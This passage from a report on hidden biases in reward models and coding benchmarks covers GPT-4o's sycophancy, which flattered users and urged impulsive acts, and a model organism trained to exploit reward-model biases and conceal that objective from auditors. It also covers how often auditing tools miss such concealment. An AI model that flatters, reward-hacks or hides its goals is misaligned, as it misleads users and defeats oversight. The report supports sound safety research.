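A team might also check judges against what models report about their own behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 language models a questionnaire about traits such as caution and wordiness, and also collected 2,500 samples of their writing. Three language models rated all the samples between them, each skipping those from its own company's models, and 151 people rated 300 of the samples.

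For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The judges' ratings agreed fairly well with the human ratings, at 0.59. Controlling for length and formatting did not weaken the correlation between the self-reports and the judges' ratings.

These three correlations show how agreement can mislead. If self-reports, judges and people had nothing in common except the true trait, the squared correlation between the judges' ratings and the trait would be

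0.53 × 0.59 / 0.18 = 1.7

A squared correlation can't exceed 1, so the assumption doesn't fit these figures. A team that made it anyway would conclude that the judges were nearly perfect and that the people measured the trait poorly, with a correlation of 0.45. The judges and the self-reports may instead reflect the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

This evidence is weak. The difference appeared for one of five traits and was barely significant (p = 0.042, with no adjustment for multiple tests). With only 25 models, chance could also explain why the three correlations don't fit a single trait. Contreras calls the pattern "suggestive, not established".

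### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from errors?

If a human rater usually picks the longer answer, they may value detail or they may be mistaking length for quality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can settle such questions.

They describe a person as a set of preferences plus a planner, meaning the process that turns preferences into actions, including any biases. They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. For any set of preferences whatsoever, there is a planner that would produce exactly this behaviour. A rater's choices, for example, fit all of these explanations:

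- The rater has no preferences and just happens to make these choices.
- The rater is perfectly rational and wanted every choice, including the slips.
- The rater wanted the opposite every time and always chose the worse option by their own standards.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation must reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three explanations above add very little to that program, so they are among the simplest.

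A realistic explanation has the same problem. Suppose we explain a rater's choices as a preference for clear answers combined with a bias towards long ones. Reversing both the preferences and how the planner uses them gives a rater who hates clarity but pursues it by mistake. This explanation predicts the same choices and takes only slightly more code. Without trusted labels, it is similarly hard to tell judges that are 80% accurate from judges that are 20% accurate.

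Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are more complex than the three absurd ones. They base this partly on the detailed ways human biases vary. For instance, one well-known bias affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish realistic preferences from their reverse.

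The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physics theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. With reward models, the choice between explanations that fit the votes equally well still matters, because developers train policies on the inferred preferences. A policy trained to value length will write differently from one trained with length treated as a bias.

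People recognise each other's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as rational. With such an assumption, a team can sometimes estimate an offset without trusted labels. For example, Arena can estimate its voters' preference for the answer on the left because everyone accepts that position has nothing to do with quality, but people don't agree in the same way about length.

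### Which assumptions make recovery possible?

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that each response reflects hidden factors, such as accuracy, tone and length, and that some of these are spurious, meaning they affect ratings without reflecting what people intend. They prove that, under certain conditions, a program can recover all the information in the non-spurious factors without mixing in any of the spurious ones.

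In the simpler case, the team names a spurious feature, such as length, and measures it for every response. The theorem requires the spurious factors to vary enough with this feature, and it defines the non-spurious factors as the largest set that is independent of the feature. Under this definition, if thorough answers are both better and longer, the method discards thoroughness because it depends on length. Huang and colleagues' regression over-corrects in the same situation.

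In the harder case, nobody can name the spurious feature, but several people rate the responses. Each rater's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors. If the raters and responses vary enough, a program can recover the factors that all the raters use. Ng and colleagues then need two more assumptions to conclude that these are the non-spurious ones:

- Every rater uses all the non-spurious factors.
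- No spurious factor influences every rater.

Suppose Ana's ratings depend on accuracy, clarity and length, while Ben's depend on accuracy, clarity and friendliness. The method correctly keeps the factors they share, accuracy and clarity, as quality. If Ben also favours long answers, it wrongly counts length as quality. If Ben never checks facts, it discards accuracy. The method therefore assumes that every genuine factor influences all raters and that no spurious factor does. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they need both assumptions, because a spurious factor that influences everyone is indistinguishable from a genuine one.

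The theorem is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument because it adds a normative assumption, that the factors all raters use are the ones that matter. This assumption is more plausible when raters have different habits, but the method can't detect an offset that all the raters share.

The experiments covered only the case with a named feature. On artificial data with known hidden factors, the recovered and true factors explained 83% of each other's variation on average. For sycophancy, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to training data, mostly in preferred answers, then tested the reward models on data in which the phrase was a less reliable clue. For a second test, they used shoe reviews in which positive reviews discussed colour and negative ones discussed size, then varied this pattern. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst test set.

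| Reward model | Planted phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| CRM, an earlier correction | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The method did best in both tests, though it was still wrong on more than a third of the comparisons. On the shoe reviews, a reward model that used all the recovered factors, including the spurious ones, reached 55% accuracy, so most of the method's 29-point gain over the ordinary model did not come from removing them. Removing the spurious factors did reduce a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. Ng and colleagues did not test the version for several raters and an unnamed feature, which a team would need for an offset nobody suspects.

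## How have offsets nobody had listed escaped correction?

Developers' accounts and a few experiments show three main ways an offset escapes correction. The team may have no test for the feature involved, a correction may shift the bias to another feature, or an error may be too small to notice until models improve.

### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

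The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward.

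Adding a useful signal such as user ratings can change which answers a combined reward favors. In an invented example, the main reward scores agreeable answers 0.2 lower than equally good candid ones, and user ratings score them 0.6 higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the combined reward, candid answers still lead by 0.04, but at 30%, agreeable answers lead by 0.04. With a KL weight β of 0.1, the main reward alone would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(−2), or 0.14, while the 30% mixture would multiply them by exp(0.4), or 1.5. The odds would therefore be 11 times as high with the mixture.

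The GPT-4o update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Its scores on tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

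The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate agreeable answers too highly, the reward and the test share that offset, just as a judge and its reference labels can.

OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of monitoring use and feedback. It changed the model's system prompt that night and restored the previous version of the model over the next two days. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

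### A fondness for goblins

Sycophancy was a known risk, although nobody had measured it before release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that few people would think to test for. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit did not lower test scores, and a single goblin in an answer could be charming.

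OpenAI found the first evidence partly by chance in November 2025, when it checked the model for verbal habits after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

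After mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that they were concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Its instructions to use playful language explained only part of the pattern.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between prompts, but the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to favour. Pairs that differed only in the creature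 words would have separated the effect of those words from the effect of playfulness.

The habit also spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it. As mentions rose in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by almost the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs become training examples and make it more likely to use the same words. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the training data for GPT-5.5.

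Removing an offset from a reward does not remove what a model has already learned from it, or clean the examples the model has written. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. Filtering by word can over-correct, since most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex against mentioning them.

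### A correction that moves the bias

A correction can itself create an offset that nobody is measuring. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the strongest length penalty made a policy overconfident. Under that penalty, leaving out a ten-token expression of doubt raised the reward by 0.8 points, whether or not the doubt was justified. The policy's stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with the area under the curve falling from 0.72 to 0.65.

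The penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the policy gave in to a user's wrong suggestion. But a separate analysis of 14,375 answers from eight language models suggests that a length penalty could encourage sycophancy elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues took the questions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts.

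A penalty of 0.001 points per character would give such an answer a lead of 0.125 points, which would multiply its odds by 3.5 at β = 0.1. This is only an illustration, because another language model decided which answers took the author's side. When the models gave a bare verdict instead of open-ended advice, the verdict was not reliably linked to length.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing a policy's answers under the corrected and uncorrected rewards can distinguish a clean correction from one that redirects the bias, provided the team measures true quality and every spurious feature. None of the 30 published works they reviewed measured how much confidence a policy trained or selected with the corrected reward stated in its answers, so none could have detected the side effect on stated confidence that Lamparth and colleagues found.

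### A policy that exploits biases it was never rewarded for

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and published the resulting model.

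The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and used preference training to teach the model to favour the answers that exploited the most over those that exploited the fewest. They held out five biases from this stage by removing every example to which any of the five could apply.

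After preference training, the model exploited the five held-out biases more, as well as five from the training, in tests with 100 suitable prompts per bias. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise to the held-out biases. The preference-trained model had apparently learned a general tendency to do what it believed reward models favour.

The experiment shows that a team could test every bias that training had rewarded and still miss others that the policy exploits. It doesn't show that a policy can discover an error it has no information about, because the documents had described all 52 biases, including the held-out ones. An ordinary policy would not start with such a list.

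The researchers then trained the model to conceal its objective, after which an automated interviewer almost never got it to mention the biases. Two less direct methods also failed: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue a text about "the assistant". Marks and colleagues had more success with these methods on the original model, which revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four original teams detected the hidden objective.

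Examining the internals of the replicated model was more informative. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a feature that became active when the model added unnecessary decimals, recommended films or exploited several other biases. The feature was also active on the training documents that described the biases, but it responded to chemistry and other technical topics too. The researchers did not test whether an investigator unaware of the biases would have recognised what the feature meant.

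*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that looks for words whose scores changed during training. When applied to a model with these 52 biases, it picked out "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of them. On Spanish or multilingual text, it also found colour words, which matched a held-out bias about Spanish answers. So a method that doesn't require naming a feature in advance may still depend on choosing text in which the feature can appear.

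Automated investigators still miss many hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* tested an investigator on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and not to admit it. With ordinary chat access and ten guesses, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%.

### Coding tests that reject correct answers

Evaluation labels can keep an offset for years if an early review misses it. SWE-bench is a coding benchmark built from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem report and changes the code, and the change counts as a success only if it passes every hidden test. Many of these tests came with the original human fix.

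OpenAI knew that some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair. In 2024, three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept for a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many faults survived this review.

The audit was prompted by slowing progress. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

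- 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description did not request. In one case, the tests covered three separate problems but the description covered only one.
- 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found 82 of them faulty (59.4%), so at least 16.4% of the full set is faulty. The 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the full set because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and unfair tests cause failures. Auditing 138 randomly chosen problems would have given an estimate for the full set. If 20% of those had been faulty, for instance, the 95% interval would have been about 13% to 27%.

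Auditing only the problems that a model often fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lax. A model tends to pass a test that accepts incomplete solutions, so the problem does not enter the audit.

Unfair tests attract little attention while models are weak, because they account for only a small share of failures. Suppose that no model can solve the 82 faulty problems. A model that scores 20% fails 80% of the benchmark, and the faulty problems make up about a fifth of its failures. For a model that scores 80%, they make up about four-fifths.

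Some models can solve faulty problems because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Compared with a model that remembers the original fix, a model that solves the problem independently is therefore underrated by the tests. This offset differs between models, so it does not cancel when they are compared.

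OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks, which were then reviewed twice, separately. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while a group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

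This filter examined the instructions and tests as well as models' attempts, so it could also catch tests that were too lax. The engineers considered lax tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate excludes any faults the filter missed.

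Models can pass some broken tasks. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the model with the best score, 80.3%, must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. A lax test may have accepted an incomplete solution, or the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated detail. Adding the full share of broken tasks to a model's score would therefore over-correct it.

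OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and notes that better models make benchmark faults easier to find, because they can run tests and inspect many attempts in detail.

### Code that passes the tests but not a human review

Even correct code may not be good enough to use. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it into the project. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They did not know which changes came from a model.

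Maintainers can be too strict or disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate became 50%. It counted changes that had failed the automatic tests as rejected.

Before this adjustment, the models scored an average of 34.9 points higher on the automatic tests than in the maintainers' reviews. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

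Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change and are as strict with good AI changes as with the human ones. Maintainers may have favoured the human changes because they could recognise code already in the project. In that case, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

The baseline is also imprecise. With only 47 human changes, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's reported error margins leave out this uncertainty, but the gap is substantial even at the low end.

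Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real failures. Others worked but were badly written, a flaw the tests were not meant to detect. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the models had only one attempt and no feedback, and clearer instructions might have helped.

The offset also varied between models. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 reached 39 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 31 minutes when scored by the automatic tests, but only 2 and 6 minutes, respectively, when scored by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark contains a narrow range of task lengths, but they suggest that automatic tests can rank models in the wrong order.

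In a small side check by METR, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, despite the apparent conflict, because METR judged particular changes, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. Tests that could reject a correct solution can also reject changes that are actually wrong. METR's sample was not random. Even with a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

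### What each case would have required

OpenAI already knew about the risk of sycophancy, and a test for it would probably have exposed the GPT-4o problem, but nobody could have been expected to write a test for goblins. A developer could compare the frequency of every word between two versions of a model, but with 50,000 words and a 5% significance level, about 2,500 would appear to have changed by chance alone. Most real changes would also be harmless, so someone would still have to decide which ones matter.

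Correcting a bias can redirect it to another feature, so the existing tests need repeating after every correction, including tests for features the correction did not target. Some of the verifier errors that Egashira and colleagues planted were rare at first and then spread, so testing before training is not enough.

Coding tests need fresh audits as scores rise, because a strong model's failures are more likely to reveal a faulty test. The audits also need to sample successes to catch tests that are too lax. Checking the tests against the original fix is not enough, because that fix will pass tests written around its own details. An engineer who solved the problem from the description alone could have shown that a correct solution fails the tests.
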